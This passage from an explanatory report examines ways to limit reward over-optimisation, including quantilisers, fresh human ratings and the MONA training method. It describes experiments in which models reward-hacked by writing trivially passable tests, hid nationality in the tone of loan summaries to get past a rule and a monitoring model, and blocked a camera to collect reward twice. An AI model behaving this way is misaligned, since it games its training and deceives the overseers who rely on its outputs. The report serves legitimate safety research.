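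| Blood glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Limiting states and actions gave almost all of the possible benefit in the glucose task, but only a small part of it in the pandemic task. For chatbots that give one answer at a time, limiting the occupancy measure is the same as limiting the answers, so only the choice of divergence matters. In that setting, the χ² penalty did slightly better than the usual KL penalty.

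The formula lets developers set a limit before they see a failure, if they can estimate the correlation r. But a sample may miss the rare cases that matter most. In a sample of 100 answers from the fooled-judge example, r would probably look like 0.7 instead of the correct 0.47. The developer would then set the multiplier √(1 − r²) at 0.71 when it should be 0.88.

### Collecting new ratings during training

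Retraining a reward model on people's ratings of the system's latest answers adds data where the reward model needs it. Nobody has to predict the failure, and the method doesn't restrict what the system can learn, but people have to spend a lot of time rating answers.

New ratings correct only the mistakes that raters notice. If the judge in the example re-rated an answer that had fooled him, he would give it another 10. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *MONA* that even live human ratings can reward flattery.

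Other researchers have proposed showing raters simulated outcomes of an answer, because raters might judge better if they could see what it led to. Farquhar and colleagues warn that rewarding outcomes gives a system an incentive to take several steps to produce outcomes that look good.

### Rewarding one step at a time

The training method *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA) resembles Christiano's approval-directed agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for the rewards that follow it. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The overseer must not base this approval on what happens afterwards. The system can still carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

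In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it had never seen. The researchers had prompted both models to start as bad programmers, which may have affected what they learned.

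In another test, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to approve them using only its summaries. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The model with ordinary training learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing an English applicant's finances less favourably than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The MONA model didn't, and scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

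The third test was a grid world in which a system could block a camera and collect a reward twice. The system became more likely to cheat this way as the researchers let it optimise over more future steps. This is direct evidence, though from a toy problem, that limiting how far ahead a system optimises can prevent a harmful plan.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that just prints the expected test answers. It also failed in the loan task when the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen model that read the summaries. The system learned to signal the applicant's nationality to that model through the tone of its summaries. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and avoid basing approval on outcomes.

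Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough to monitor and correct. The attack on Hugging Face makes that advice look less sound for current agents, because it involved many steps aimed at satisfying a scorer. Nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented the attack.

### The cost of restraint

Training with MONA means giving up plans whose value an overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, the Go program, that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Quantilisers have a similar drawback. If a person would think of a useful plan once in a million attempts, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a million to find it reliably, and the bound then allows a million times the base distribution's harm. Message limits in a tree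 of copies also block good ideas along with bad ones.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects general limits on the strength of optimisation because they would restrict all of a system's planning, not just the harmful part, and so would probably reduce performance significantly. It is more favourable to short horizons like MONA's. General limits also depend on cheating taking more optimisation to find than the intended behaviour, which isn't always true. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained began to behave harmfully within a few rounds.

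A company that limits its system may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. Carey's post *when to use quantilization* suggests looking for tasks where doing somewhat better than a person would be enough, but leaves open whether any important task meets that description.

But over-optimisation also makes products worse, so developers have commercial reasons to stop before that point, whether or not they worry about catastrophe. In *Correlated Proxies*, the policies optimised without a limit did far worse than the base policies they were meant to improve. OpenAI withdrew a flattering model in 2025 and shelved an unreliable one in 2026.

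Those reasons apply only to failures that developers or customers can see. In the example with the fooled judge, the 10% quantiliser's answers average a score of 2.6 and a true value of 1.0. Keeping the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers raises the average score to 8.0 and lowers the average true value to −12. Customers who judged answers as the judge does would choose the system that keeps the highest-scoring answer, though they would choose the quantiliser if they knew the true values.
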